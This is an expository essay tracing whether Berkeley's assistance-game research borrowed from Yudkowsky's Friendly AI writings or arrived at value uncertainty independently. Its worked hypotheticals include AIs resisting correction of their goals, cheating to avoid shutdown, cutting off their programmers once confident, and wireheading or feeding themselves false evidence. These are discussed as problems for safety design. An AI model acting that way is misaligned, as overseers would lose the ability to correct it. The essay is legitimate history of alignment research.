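# Friendly AI and Assistance Games: Influence or Independent Reinvention

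## What is being compared, and how can borrowing be told from reinvention?

In 2001, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and AI researcher, gave the name "Friendly AI" to the project of building a very capable artificial intelligence whose goals stay good for humans. Assistance games are mathematical models in which a human and a machine share one measure of success, the human's preferences, which the machine has to learn as it acts. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and several colleagues began publishing work on them in 2016. Both Friendly AI and assistance games rely on value uncertainty, which means that the machine holds a probability distribution over what it ought to want instead of one fixed goal. Yudkowsky wrote about this idea fifteen years before the Berkeley group did. The group may have taken it from him, directly or indirectly,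 or may have reached it independently.

Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute, a small non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He announced a first draft of his theory in April 2001, in an e-mail headed *"Friendly AI" appears at last!*, and finished it that June. The finished version, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), proposed that an AI treat its highest goals as guesses about a target outside itself and correct those guesses with evidence, which he called external reference semantics. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) suggested a target: the AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more and thought better.

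The Berkeley work grew out of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), a technique for inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turned IRL into a game between a human who knows the goal and a robot that does not. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examined when such a robot will let a human switch it off. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treated a designer's written goal as a clue to what the designer meant. Russell then put the case to general readers in his book *Human Compatible*, built on three principles that Quanta Magazine soon reprinted.

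In order of date:

- 1998: Russell, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments*, a short conference paper on IRL
- 2000: Andrew Ng and Russell, *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*
- 2001: Yudkowsky, *Creating Friendly AI*
- 2004: Yudkowsky, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*
- 2014: Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher, *Superintelligence*
- 2016: Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*
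- 2016: Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, *The Off-Switch Game*
- 2017: Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, *Inverse Reward Design*
- 2019: Russell, *Human Compatible*

IRL is three years older than *Creating Friendly AI*, so the Berkeley group cannot have got its basic technique from Yudkowsky. But he could have influenced the group's later move from using IRL to teach robots to using uncertainty about goals to keep powerful machines safe.

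### Rewards, decision processes and beliefs

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. A reward function assigns a number to each state or outcome an agent passes through, and the agent tries to maximize the total over time. Writing a good reward function is hard. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use an example from Russell's own textbook, in which a vacuum robot earns reward for cleaning up dirt. The robot earns the most reward by repeatedly dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again.

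Researchers usually describe the agent's situation as a Markov decision process. In the version that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use for inverse reward design, it has five parts: the possible states of the world, the agent's possible actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state from the present state and action, a reward function, and a horizon, the number of steps the agent plans for. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward. The formalism determines what the agent should do once it has a reward function, but does not specify where that function comes from. Value uncertainty is one way to address that gap.

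The remaining piece is how an agent updates its beliefs. A prior is the probability an agent gives a hypothesis before seeing some evidence, and a posterior is the probability it gives afterwards. Bayes's rule calculates the posterior from the prior and the evidence. Yudkowsky imagines an AI wondering whether some action X is Friendly. X is Friendly in 90,000 of 100,000 possible worlds, so the prior is 90%. The programmer says "X is Friendly" in 72,000 of those 90,000 worlds, and says it by mistake in 100 of the other 10,000. Once the AI hears this, 72,100 worlds remain possible, so the posterior is 72,000 out of 72,100, or 99.86%. If the programmer says nothing, the probability still rises a little, to 95.24%, because in this example programmers are more likely to speak up about bad actions than good ones.

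The Berkeley group's example uses the same arithmetic in a different setting. A robot helps a human make paperclips and staples without knowing how much the human values each. A paperclip is worth some number between 0 and 1, a staple is worth 1 minus that number, and the robot starts by treating every number as equally likely. The human can make only two items, and makes two staples. If humans do this whenever a paperclip is worth less than 1/3, the robot's belief about a paperclip's value narrows to the range from 0 to 1/3, with an average of 1/6. The robot can make either 50 of each item or 90 of one kind. Before seeing the human's choice, its best option was 50 of each, with an expected value of 50 against 45 for 90 of one kind. Now 90 staples have an expected value of 75 and the mixed batch is still worth 50, so it makes staples.

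Friendly AI and assistance games share the idea that the machine does not know the true objective and treats what people say and do as evidence about it.

Uncertainty about its goal changes how an agent behaves only if the agent can get evidence about that goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out in the off-switch paper that an agent that can never learn more about its reward function behaves exactly as if it had been given the average of all the candidates. Yudkowsky had earlier made a related point about a system whose goals merely carry adjustable numbers. He wrote that these numbers are only the strengths of the goals, and that "Calling this quantitative strength a “probability” doesn't make it one." The comparison therefore excludes machines that balance several weighted goals and machines that simply obey orders.

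### Five possible histories

Direct borrowing would mean that somebody in the Berkeley group read Yudkowsky's texts and adopted the design. Borrowing could also have been indirect. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* is the obvious intermediary, since it discusses Yudkowsky's proposals and the Berkeley group cites it, but someone could also have passed on the design in conversation.

Another possibility is that the group borrowed the problem but not the method. Friendly AI writers may have persuaded them that a capable machine would resist correction, and they may then have solved that problem with their own tools. The off-switch paper somewhat fits this account. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call their model "similar in spirit" to the shutdown problem that Nate Soares and colleagues at MIRI posed in 2015, and then offer an alternative formulation of it.

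Both lines might also descend from a common older source. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues open their 2016 paper with a 1960 warning from the mathematician Norbert Wiener that people had better be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really desire. They also cite the older story of King Midas. Both lines could also have drawn on probability theory and the theory of rational choice. The last possibility is independent reinvention, in which two groups faced the same problem and reached the same answer.

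These histories should leave different traces.

| History | Citations | Personal accounts | Vocabulary | Formal detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct borrowing | Yudkowsky's 2001 or 2004 text, cited for the design itself | A group member recalls reading it before 2016 | Terms peculiar to Yudkowsky, such as "supergoal" | Optional or odd features of the 2001 design recur |
| Borrowing through intermediaries | The go-between, cited for the design | A book or a conversation, with the original hazy or absent | The go-between's terms | The outline survives and the particulars drop out |
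| Problem but not method | Friendly AI writers for the danger, other fields for the solution | Persuaded of the risk by one circle, equipped by another | Shared words for what goes wrong, separate words for the remedy | Little match beyond the statement of the problem |
| Common older source | The same earlier authors on both sides | The same early reading on both sides | Shared terms already current before 2001 | The match stops where the older source stops |
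| Independent reinvention | None, or one added once the work was done | Separate routes, ideally with dated drafts | Each field's ordinary terms | A match only where the problem forces one |

More than one row may be true. The Berkeley papers have several authors, who may not have read the same things, and a single paper can take its safety concern from one source and its mathematics from another. In the inverse reward design paper, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write that using human behaviour as observations about the reward function is "far from new", and they credit IRL and related work in robotics. This passage is about the inference technique, so it doesn't establish where the safety argument came from.

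### Why likeness proves little

Sociologists of science have collected cases of independent discovery for more than a century, and these cases are a reason not to infer borrowing from resemblance. In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of some 150 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, built on their list and, with Elinor Barber, closely examined 264 such "multiples". Merton argues that a discovery becomes nearly inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough investigators are working on the problem. The discoveries can be years apart, because often one person publishes a result, nobody notices, and someone else finds it again later. Merton adds that scholars had repeatedly rediscovered this theory for at least 150 years.

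He had put the point more strongly in 1961, writing that all discoveries are in principle multiples and that those made only once are the ones "requiring special explanation". The essay *Classics in Historiography of Science* reproduces the passage.

The conditions for independent reinvention seem to hold in this case. Bayes's rule and expected utility theory were standard tools well before 2001, and warnings about machines with the wrong purpose were by then forty years old. Someone who combines these ideas may well conclude that the machine should be uncertain about its purpose. The fifteen-year gap and the earlier text's circulation outside academic journals also fit the pattern of neglected work whose ideas later researchers rediscover on their own.

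Lists of independent discoveries show that reinvention is common, but they cannot show what share of similar ideas it accounts for. Ogburn and Thomas gathered cases that people already accepted as independent, and had no reason to record resemblances that turned out to be borrowing. Yudkowsky's text was also on the open web, where anyone curious about the subject could find it.

A general likeness is thus roughly what one would expect under any of the five histories. A shared arbitrary detail is more informative, because nothing in the problem requires it. As a small example, the Berkeley group could have had their robot make any office supplies, and one of the two they chose was paperclips. Quanta Magazine traces the thought experiment of a superintelligent machine that turns the world into a paperclip factory to Bostrom in 2003, and Yudkowsky wrote in 2004 of an AI that tiles the solar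 system with paperclips. The Berkeley group's choice is probably a nod to the literature on AI risk. That would show they knew the literature but not that they found their method there, since by 2016 the paperclip story was much more widely known than the technical content of *Creating Friendly AI*.

### What a missing citation is worth

A missing citation is weak evidence for either borrowing or reinvention. People cannot cite a text they have never encountered, but they also leave out things they have read, because space is short, because reviewers expect references to the academic literature, or because a debt seems too diffuse to attribute to one document. Merton describes the sociologist Pitirim Sorokin raging at colleagues who passed off old ideas as new. Even Sorokin thought most of them were ignorant of earlier work, and he put deliberate plagiarists at "an insignificant fraction".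 The lack of a public dispute would also be weak evidence. In Merton and Barber's sample, 92% of the multiples from before 1700 led to fights over priority, but only 33% of those from the first half of the twentieth century did.

People can also borrow an idea and honestly forget that they did. Merton uses the word cryptomnesia for mistaking a half-remembered idea for a new one, and gives the example of the statistician W. Allen Wallis. In 1956 Wallis and a co-author published a textbook that numbered each table by the page it stood on. An economist wrote to say that a 1932 handbook had used the same system. Wallis was nearly certain he had the handbook in his office. He did not recall ever looking into it, but granted that he might have seen the numbering, forgotten it and then thought it up again. Since Wallis could not settle where his own idea came from, an outsider working from a bibliography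 will often do no better.

Personal accounts have the same weakness. The physiologist Otto Loewi used to say that the experiment that proved the chemical transmission of nerve impulses came to him in the night, until a former student reminded him that he had reported the basic idea eighteen years earlier. Personal accounts are still useful, especially when they name places and dates that others can check, and they are much more credible when a draft, letter or recorded talk from the time supports them.

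## What did early Friendly AI writing say about a machine unsure of its own goals?

*Creating Friendly AI* divides an AI's goals into supergoals, which are ends in themselves, and subgoals, which the AI pursues only because it predicts they will lead to a supergoal. Friendliness is the single supergoal at the top, and every other goal, including self-improvement, is a means to it. The AI can correct its own subgoals, because if it learns that an activity does not lead to Friendliness, it has no reason to continue. It cannot correct a bad supergoal in the same way, because it has nothing higher to check the supergoal against. Yudkowsky wanted a goal system that could recover when programmers got a supergoal wrong.

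He illustrates the problem with imaginary conversations. A programmer tells an AI to love its mommy and daddy, and the AI decides to turn the universe into copies of the programmer. The programmer protests that this isn't what "love" meant. The AI replies that revising its goals would make the copies less likely. In the next version, the programmers have added a patch that makes the AI's real goal their satisfaction with its goal system. The AI then proposes to rewire their brains for maximum satisfaction. The patch fails because it is one more goal that the AI treats as "correct by definition".

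### Why a fixed goal resists correction

Yudkowsky sets out the argument with an AI that has three supergoals, G1, G2 and G3, and programmers who want to delete G3. The AI blocks the change because its future self would then pursue, and so fulfil, all three of its current goals, rather than only G1 and G2. The AI need not be hostile or value its own survival to do this. It only has to judge both futures by its current goals. Yudkowsky allows that an AI might rationally give in if its makers threatened to destroy it, though cheating would be more rational still if it expected to get away with it.

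Subgoals don't cause this trouble. Suppose the AI pursues S1 because it believes that S1 leads to G1. Before any new evidence comes in, it can consider the policy of dropping S1 if evidence shows that S1 doesn't lead to G1. It will approve of this policy because it expects such evidence only if S1 really is useless, and because protecting S1 against all evidence would harm G1. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to treat its supergoals the same way, which required something the supergoals could be wrong about.

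In *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), Eliezer Yudkowsky compares three things an AI might take as its goal. The first is whatever its memory currently holds under the label "Friendliness". An AI with this goal could succeed by overwriting the memory with something easier, a failure known as wireheading. The second is a fixed description, such as fulfilling requests and not violating people's wishes. This AI gains nothing by overwriting the description, because the resulting future would not fit the original description, but for the same reason it will resist its programmers' attempts to improve it. The third is something outside the AI that its description only approximates, an approach called external reference semantics. The AI still chooses actions by its current description, because it has nothing better, but it treats that description as a hypothesis.

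The uncertainty then gives the AI a reason to ask its programmers. Yudkowsky supposes that Friendliness could turn out to be either X or Y, and that the AI has a 90% chance of choosing correctly if it asks and a 50% chance if it doesn't. A more capable AI can reason, without listing the possibilities, that the programmers can probably help it find out what Friendliness is.

He also shows when this uncertainty affects the AI's choice of plan. If a plan has a 90% chance of matching the AI's description of Friendliness, and the description has a 90% chance of being correct, the plan has an 81% chance of being Friendly. Doubt about the description usually makes no difference, because it lowers every plan's score by the same proportion, but it matters when a plan affects what the AI can learn. Suppose the AI could raise its plan's chance of matching the description to 95% by cutting off its programmers.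 The plan would then have an 85.5% chance of being Friendly. If the AI keeps listening, the chance of a match stays at 90%, but suppose the programmers' corrections raise the description's chance of being correct to 99%. The plan would then have an 89.1% chance of being Friendly, so the AI keeps listening.

This calculation includes no separate command to obey, and Yudkowsky firmly rejected adding one. The AI lets its programmers alter its supergoals because those supergoals may be wrong, and he thought a higher goal of letting them do so would be exploitable and prone to failure. But a machine that defers only because it is uncertain has less reason to defer as it learns, a difficulty that later writers called fully updated deference. For example, if the AI is already 99% sure of its description and listening would only raise this to 99.9%, cutting the programmers off scores about 94% and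 listening about 90%.

### Programmers' statements as evidence

The AI receives what its programmers say as keystrokes, and it needs some reason to treat those keystrokes as information about Friendliness. Yudkowsky's reason is what he calls Bayesian sensory binding. An observation is evidence for a state of the world if it is likely when the world is in that state and unlikely otherwise. Seeing a red ball is good evidence that one is there because people rarely see one when there isn't. The AI likewise models its programmers as objects in the world that know something about Friendliness, and whose knowledge causes what they type.

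The strength of this evidence depends heavily on how often false alarms occur. Yudkowsky gives the example of a disease that 1% of people have, and a test that misses 2% of cases and wrongly flags 10% of healthy people. Among 10,000 people, 98 with the disease test positive, but so do 990 without it, so a positive result means only a 9% chance of having the disease. His AI expects far fewer false alarms from its programmers. In the earlier example of action X, the programmer rightly calls X unFriendly in 9,000 of the 100,000 possible worlds and mistakenly does so in only 9. A warning therefore raises the probability that X is unFriendly from 10% to 99.9%. If programmers gave false alarms as often as the medical test does, the same warning would raise it only to 50%.

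The AI learns from its programmers that they are reliable, which is circular. Yudkowsky accepts this because the AI can test their reliability. If one in five of the statements they label 99% certain turns out to be false, the AI will start to read "99%" as meaning 80%. Exaggerating to make the AI more careful is therefore self-defeating. Suppose the AI also reads about human nature on the internet and decides there is at least a 0.2% chance that its programmers' biases led them to overstate everything they told it. No statement of theirs can then give it more than 99.8% confidence, including a statement that they are trustworthy.

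### Asking what caused the programmers' statements

External reference semantics does not account for where the programmers got their knowledge. Yudkowsky shows why this matters with a traffic-control AI whose programmers tell it, one vehicle at a time, that each vehicle should travel to its destination at 40 miles per hour. An accident stops them before they reach vehicle 4,145. An AI that treats every instruction as a separate, unexplained fact has no basis for deciding what to do with this vehicle, but one that suspects the instructions have a common cause, such as a general rule in the programmers' minds, will guess 40 miles per hour.

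Yudkowsky used the term "shaper/anchor semantics" for looking behind statements to their causes. A shaper is anything that helps produce a person's moral conclusions or modifies another shaper. Suppose somebody proposes that requests from people whose surnames end in "p" should count for half. Most people would refuse at once because they believe in moral equality, a belief that comes from a more basic tendency to demand a reason for treating anyone as an exception. An AI that has learned these shapers can predict the refusal without having heard of the proposal before. An anchor marks a conclusion whose causes the AI does not fully know. If the programmers feel that something is wrong but explain it with a bad argument, the AI can discard the argument, still suspect that a good reason exists, and look for it.

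Shapers let the AI recover when its programmers tell it something false. Yudkowsky imagines a planet where two parties, the Dexters and the Sinisters, both want fewer accidents but disagree about which side of the road is safer to drive on. In his example, Sinister programmers build a traffic AI and tell it that keeping cars to the left is Friendly, when in fact keeping right is safer. The AI starts out 50% confident in this statement. It expects to hear it in 90% of the worlds where it is true and 10% of those where it is false, so hearing it raises the AI's confidence to 90%. With external reference semantics alone, accident statistics would not change its mind, because it treats the programmers' statements as evidence about Friendliness but has not been told that crashes are evidence too.

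With shaper/anchor semantics, the AI asks why cars should keep left. The programmers answer that they want to save lives and that keeping left does so. The wish to save lives is the shaper, and the claim about keeping left is a belief the AI can check. Suppose it compares two similar cities and finds 30 road deaths a year where cars keep left and 20 where they keep right. It corrects the false belief, keeps the shaper, and concludes that cars should keep right. If it is 95% sure that it has found the programmers' real reason and 98% sure of what the statistics show, it can be at least 93% confident in the new conclusion. Yudkowsky outlines this correction without the numbers. The AI takes the programmer's value, removes the factual error, and works out what the programmer should have said.

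A deliberate lie would do much more damage than an honest mistake. A mistake about roads gives the AI little reason to doubt what the programmers said on other subjects, or the methods they taught it for finding errors. If the AI catches them lying, it has to consider that they also lied about those methods and about their own honesty. Yudkowsky calls the result a philosophical crisis, in which the AI may lose most of its reasons for believing anything the programmers told it.

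He didn't expect a young AI to do any of this well. Human philosophy is among the most sophisticated subjects, and he thought an immature AI's guesses about shapers might be useless or right only by coincidence. In the traffic example, a sensible young AI would therefore check its new conclusion with the programmers before moving any cars.

### Errors in the machine's own construction

Programmers can also make mistakes in the code, the architecture or the theory behind them. Yudkowsky tried to cover these with causal validity semantics, under which the AI regards itself as the product of a chain of causes running from its makers' intentions to its present state. In his first example, an AI means to type "friendly", but something makes it type "frqendly". Unless it has some particular reason to prefer the new spelling, it deletes the "q", because the letter played no part in its plan. He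 calls such an interruption an extraneous cause. Other extraneous causes include a radiation strike that flips a bit in the AI's memory, a buggy line of code, and a programmer's design for a goal system that does not do what the programmer imagined. The AI should want to repair such a goal system.

He suggests teaching this idea with typing errors. The programmer types "You have been Fierndly", corrects it, and explains that a finger slipped. The AI learns that an intention lay behind the keystrokes and that the keystrokes may not match it. Later lessons cover cases where the programmer typed the intended words but was wrong about the facts, and then errors in the programmer's ways of thinking. In the most extreme case, the programmers tell the AI that they should never have given it causal validity semantics, and ideally it would agree and rewrite itself.

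The principle behind this is that an effect cannot be more valid than its cause. Yudkowsky saw that the principle undermines itself, because tracing causes back past the programmers and past evolution leaves no valid cause for anything. He answered that the AI should evaluate its principles together, using them to check one another, and should not let any single principle justify itself. He admitted that he was "still slightly shaky" on where validity first enters the chain, and described his conclusion as recent and very tentative.

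In the Berkeley group's inverse reward design, an AI infers what its designer meant by one reward function. Causal validity semantics, by contrast, would let an AI question every part of its design, including the part that lets it do so.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

In 2001, the target of the AI's hypotheses was roughly the morality left after removing everything peculiar to the individual programmer. Programmers who did their honest best were good sources of information about Friendliness, but they did not define it. Yudkowsky changed the target in 2004, which also changed the programmers' role.

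Yudkowsky introduces the new target with an example. Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's decision is for box A, but his volition is for box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) extends this to all of humanity and to much larger changes than learning one fact. The AI works out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up farther together. It then acts where those wishes agree.

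Much of the earlier design survives. The target is still outside the AI, which still tries to estimate it from evidence. Yudkowsky says that approximating the answer should be "a question of simple fact, to which simple Bayesian intelligence suffices". The AI also still looks for the causes of what people say. Another of his examples applies the method of shapers to Fred instead of the programmer. Fred decides to kill Steve and explains that Steve hurts people. Examining Fred's mind shows that the real cause is hatred, and that Fred sincerely believes hatred is never a reason to kill. The AI concludes that Fred's volition does not include killing Steve.

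Nobody can tell the AI what the right answer is. Yudkowsky imagines Fred as a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers, and asks what Fred would want the code of a Friendly AI to look like. Fred would need years of education before he could answer, and different possible future Freds would give different answers. Yudkowsky calls this gap "distance". If the distance is short, Fred would readily agree with his extrapolated wish once somebody explained it, but if it is long, he would find the wish incomprehensible. The programmers don't know the right answer either, and Yudkowsky says they deserve no larger vote than anyone else. So the AI cannot get far by treating their statements as reports from people who know. Yudkowsky suggests that it might instead use a complete readout of a person's brain state, or an approximate model of their mind.

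Yudkowsky also uses uncertainty to decide when an AI should act. "Spread" is how unpredictable an extrapolated wish is, and "muddle" is how much it contradicts itself. When there is too much of either, a young AI leaves the problem pending and calls a programmer, suspends itself or shuts down in a controlled way, rather than acting on its best guess. It needs less agreement to act on a wish to prevent something than on a wish to bring something about. Yudkowsky considers letting a "Last Judge" look at the predicted outcome and return a single yes or no before the system starts for good. Until then, the programmers may stop the project but may not adjust its output to their taste: "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." Afterwards they have no special role, whereas the robot in an assistance game keeps learning from the person it helps.

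In the 2004 essay, Yudkowsky looks back at his original problem and restates it in standard terms. A self-modifying machine that maximizes expected utility with a constant utility function will not let anyone tamper with that function, so he needed a correctable utility function that would stay correctable as the machine changed itself. He says that he knew the mathematics when he began but not the standard names, so he made up "silly names" of his own. Anyone who borrowed the idea after 2004 could therefore have taken it in ordinary decision-theoretic language. This makes the absence of words such as "supergoal" from the Berkeley papers weaker evidence against influence than it would be if the 2001 text were the only source.

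### Dewey's value learner

In *Learning What to Value* (2011), Daniel Dewey argued that reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to maximize a reward signal, is a poor basis for a very intelligent machine, because maximizing rewards is not what humans want it to do. He proposed a formula for an agent that does not know its utility function at first, but learns it and maximizes it. Someone must tell the agent what counts as evidence about that function.

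Let *h* stand for a complete interaction history, meaning everything the agent does and observes from beginning to end. A reinforcement learner scores an action *a* by adding up the rewards in each possible history and weighting each total by how likely that history is:

Score(*a*) = Σ over *h* of P(*h* | past, *a*) × (total reward in *h*)

Dewey's agent replaces the total reward with an average over a pool of candidate utility functions *U*:

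Score(*a*) = Σ over *h* of P(*h* | past, *a*) × [ Σ over *U* of P(*U* | *h*) × *U*(*h*) ]

Here P(*h* | past, *a*) is the probability of a history given what has happened so far and the action being considered. P(*U* | *h*) is the probability that *U* is the right utility function given that history, and *U*(*h*) is how good the history is according to *U*. The agent takes the action with the highest score. It weighs the utility functions by the evidence it would have at the end of each history, so it can see in advance that gathering evidence is worthwhile.

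The online post *Value learners & wireheading* explains the rule with a drone that has to deliver a sandwich to someone who is either at home or at work. The drone thinks there is a 60% chance that home is right, so its expected score for flying there at once is 0.6. If it phones first, it will learn the right place, but the sandwich will arrive late and be worth only 0.95. The drone phones because 0.95 is higher than 0.6.

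The problem lies in P(*U* | *h*), the rule for what counts as evidence. Suppose the home is nearby and the drone can play itself a recording of its owner saying "home", which lowers its score by only 0.01. If the rule counts the recording as the owner's word, this plan scores 0.99 and beats phoning. If the rule treats a recording the drone chose to play as uninformative, the probability of "home" stays at 60% and the drone gains nothing by playing it. In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) analysed when an agent that is still learning its values will bias what it learns in this way, and described an "indifferent" agent that avoids the problem. Armstrong knew of no earlier formal treatment, but Yudkowsky had published an informal warning by 2001, writing that carelessly defined probabilistic supergoals would become "mere proxies for whichever events or signals can adjust the supergoals".

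The references in Dewey's paper show little sign of a debt to Yudkowsky. Only one of the eight entries is by him, a 2008 chapter on artificial intelligence as a factor in global risk. The list omits *Creating Friendly AI* and *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, and it has no papers on inverse reinforcement learning. Dewey motivates the work with the mathematician I. J. Good's theory that very intelligent machines would repeatedly improve themselves. Two other entries are by Marcus Hutter, who devised AIXI, an idealized agent that weighs every computable hypothesis about its surroundings. LessWrong's *value learning* page describes Dewey's agent as comparable to AIXI. Another entry is the standard AI textbook by Russell and Peter Norvig. Dewey therefore acknowledges Yudkowsky on the danger, at most, and does not credit him with the design. Dewey may still have known the earlier texts without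 citing them.

People close to this debate seem to have remembered Dewey's version better than the one from 2001. LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky founded, lists CEV among proposals for giving machines human values but credits Dewey with suggesting value learning in 2011. Armstrong also cites Dewey, along with a 2012 paper by Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt, for the suggestion that agents should learn values during development. A reader of this literature could easily have learned about agents uncertain of their utility function without encountering external reference semantics. This makes it more plausible that Berkeley researchers borrowed the idea through intermediaries than directly from the 2001 text.

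### What the texts lacked

None of these texts contains an algorithm that a programmer could run. Yudkowsky thought external reference semantics was simple enough to add to any existing AI system that stored its goals as explicit statements, but he described only how such a system should behave. In 2004 he said the essay left out the technical side. Dewey's formula is exact, but it sums over every possible future and every candidate utility function, which is far too much for any computer in a realistic setting.

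There were no experiments either. Yudkowsky described the probabilities in his example of a programmer's statement as "pulled out of a hat", and was not sure that numerical probabilities were a good idea at all. He expected that people could rely on the theory more once they were building research systems based on it. No such system appears in *Creating Friendly AI*, in the CEV essay or in Dewey's formula, so nobody could measure how a machine that was uncertain of its goals differed from one that wasn't.

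Early Friendly AI writing differs most from the later Berkeley work in that it does not model the human as someone who chooses actions. In the numerical examples of 2001, the programmer is a source of messages with fixed chances of being right, wrong or silent. Yudkowsky does discuss how people might exaggerate to influence the AI, and how the AI would learn to discount this, but he does not model each side as choosing its actions in light of the other's. CEV treats humans as minds for the AI to extrapolate. Dewey's formula has no separate symbol for humans and includes anything they do in the history *h*. The abstract of Nate Soares's paper on value learning, announced in MIRI's *New report* (2015), still listed open problems in learning values from labelled examples and raised questions about how to build systems that model their operators' preferences and act on them.

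## Where else did the idea of inferring an unknown objective come from?

*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) reproduces the definition of inverse reinforcement learning from Russell's 1998 paper. In that definition, an observer has measurements of an agent's behaviour in a variety of circumstances, measurements of what the agent senses, and a model of its environment, and has to determine the reward function the agent is optimizing.

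Russell wanted to explain the behavior of animals and people, whose rewards nobody can observe directly. Lecture slides from McGill University (2024) give foraging bees and singing birds as examples, and refer students to the introduction of Andrew Ng and Russell's 2000 paper. A biologist could watch which flowers a bee visits and work out how it weighs nectar against flying distance. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) could also help a machine learn a skill by watching someone who has it.

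Ng and Russell gave both uses in the abstract of *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Neither use concerns the danger of a capable machine pursuing the wrong goal, and Russell's 1998 definition does not mention that danger either.

### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Ng and Russell began by describing the full set of reward functions that would make an observed policy optimal. This set is always large. If every state has a reward of zero, every policy earns the same total, so the observed policy is optimal whatever it is. Doubling all the rewards also leaves the optimal policy unchanged. They called this problem degeneracy.

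Less trivial rewards can be just as hard to tell apart. Ramachandran and Amir describe an agent that keeps returning to one state, s1. Its usual action there leads back to s1 with probability 0.4, and to s2 or s3 with probability 0.3 each. The agent may value s1 itself, or it may go there for the chance of reaching s2, or for the chance of reaching s3. Its behaviour so far fits all three explanations, but if a direct route to s2 opened, the agent would act differently depending on which is true.

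Ng and Russell's remedy was to choose the reward function that most clearly separates the observed policy from the alternatives. Suppose someone always takes the lift and never the stairs. A reward of zero for both fits this behaviour but gives the person no reason to avoid the stairs. A higher reward for the lift gives them a reason, so the rule selects it instead. Linear programming can find such a reward efficiently, but the rule is a heuristic, and the true reward may be different.

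The observer must also assume something about how well the agent pursues its goals. A chess player who loses every game may be trying to win and playing badly, or trying to lose and playing well. Armstrong and Mindermann later showed that an observer generally cannot infer both a person's reward function and how the person turns rewards into actions, according to *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025). Researchers must therefore assume a model of human behaviour or learn one from other data. Yudkowsky's work on shapers addressed a similar difficulty, since his AI had to decide which of its programmers' statements reflected their values and which reflected mistakes.

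### Learning to drive from a demonstration

Pieter Abbeel, who later co-wrote papers with Russell's group, worked on IRL as a student of Ng's at Stanford. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) started from the difficulty of writing a reward function for driving. A driver balances speed against the distance to other cars, the kerb and pedestrians, and may also prefer one lane or dislike changing lanes. Abbeel and Ng could both drive competently, but doubted that they could put numbers on these trade-offs. They wrote that in practice engineers kept adjusting a reward function by hand until the machine behaved as they wanted. This is the problem of a badly stated objective, but they presented it as an obstacle to using reinforcement learning more widely, not as a danger.

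Their method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as being in the right lane or having just hit another car. The weights are unknown. For any policy π, let μ(π) be the list of expected feature totals over time, with later steps counting for less. If *w* is the list of weights, the value of the policy is

Value(π) = *w* · μ(π)

The dot means that each total is multiplied by its weight and the results are added up. The algorithm then works as follows:

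1. Pick any policy and calculate its feature totals.
2. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. Stop if that margin is very small.
4. Otherwise, calculate the best policy for those weights, add it to the collection and return to step 2.

When the algorithm stops, some mixture of the policies it has found has nearly the same feature totals as the expert. This mixture therefore earns nearly the same reward as the expert, whatever the true weights are. Abbeel and Ng point out that the algorithm may never recover the true reward function and doesn't need to.

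They tested it in a simulator of a busy highway. One of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles, and the algorithm then looked for a policy with the same feature totals. The "nice" style put avoiding collisions first, while the "nasty" style was to hit as many cars as possible. The algorithm reproduced all five styles. For the nasty style, the demonstration scored 0.117 on collisions and the learned policy scored 0.133, and the algorithm gave collisions a positive weight. For the nice style, the scores were 0.0000 and 0.0001, and the weight was negative.

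The nasty driver shows how far this technique was from Friendly AI. The algorithm was designed to match the expert, and it could not evaluate whether the expert's goal was good or whether the demonstration contained a mistake. A person inspected the candidate policies and chose one, which the machine then followed with no remaining uncertainty about the reward that could change its behaviour.

### Keeping several rewards in play

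Ramachandran and Amir argued that behaviour usually contains too little information to single out one reward function, so the learner should keep a probability distribution over all of them. They start with a prior and treat each of the expert's actions as evidence. The expert can make mistakes, but is more likely to choose an action the more it is worth:

P(action *a* in state *s* | reward *R*) ∝ exp(α × *Q*(*s*, *a*, *R*))

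Here *Q* is the total reward the expert can expect from taking the action and then acting as well as possible, and α measures how reliably the expert picks good actions. If α is zero, the expert chooses at random and an observer can learn nothing from the choices. If α is very large, the expert almost never makes a mistake. Researchers often call an expert modeled this way noisily rational.

For example, suppose a robot wants to know whether Ann prefers tea or coffee, and it considers the two equally likely. Her preferred drink is worth 1 to her and the other is worth 0, and α is 1. If Ann prefers tea, she chooses it with probability *e*/(*e* + 1), or about 0.73. If she prefers coffee, she still chooses tea with probability 0.27. Ann chooses tea. By Bayes's rule, the probability that she prefers it is now

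(0.5 × 0.73) / (0.5 × 0.73 + 0.5 × 0.27) = 0.73

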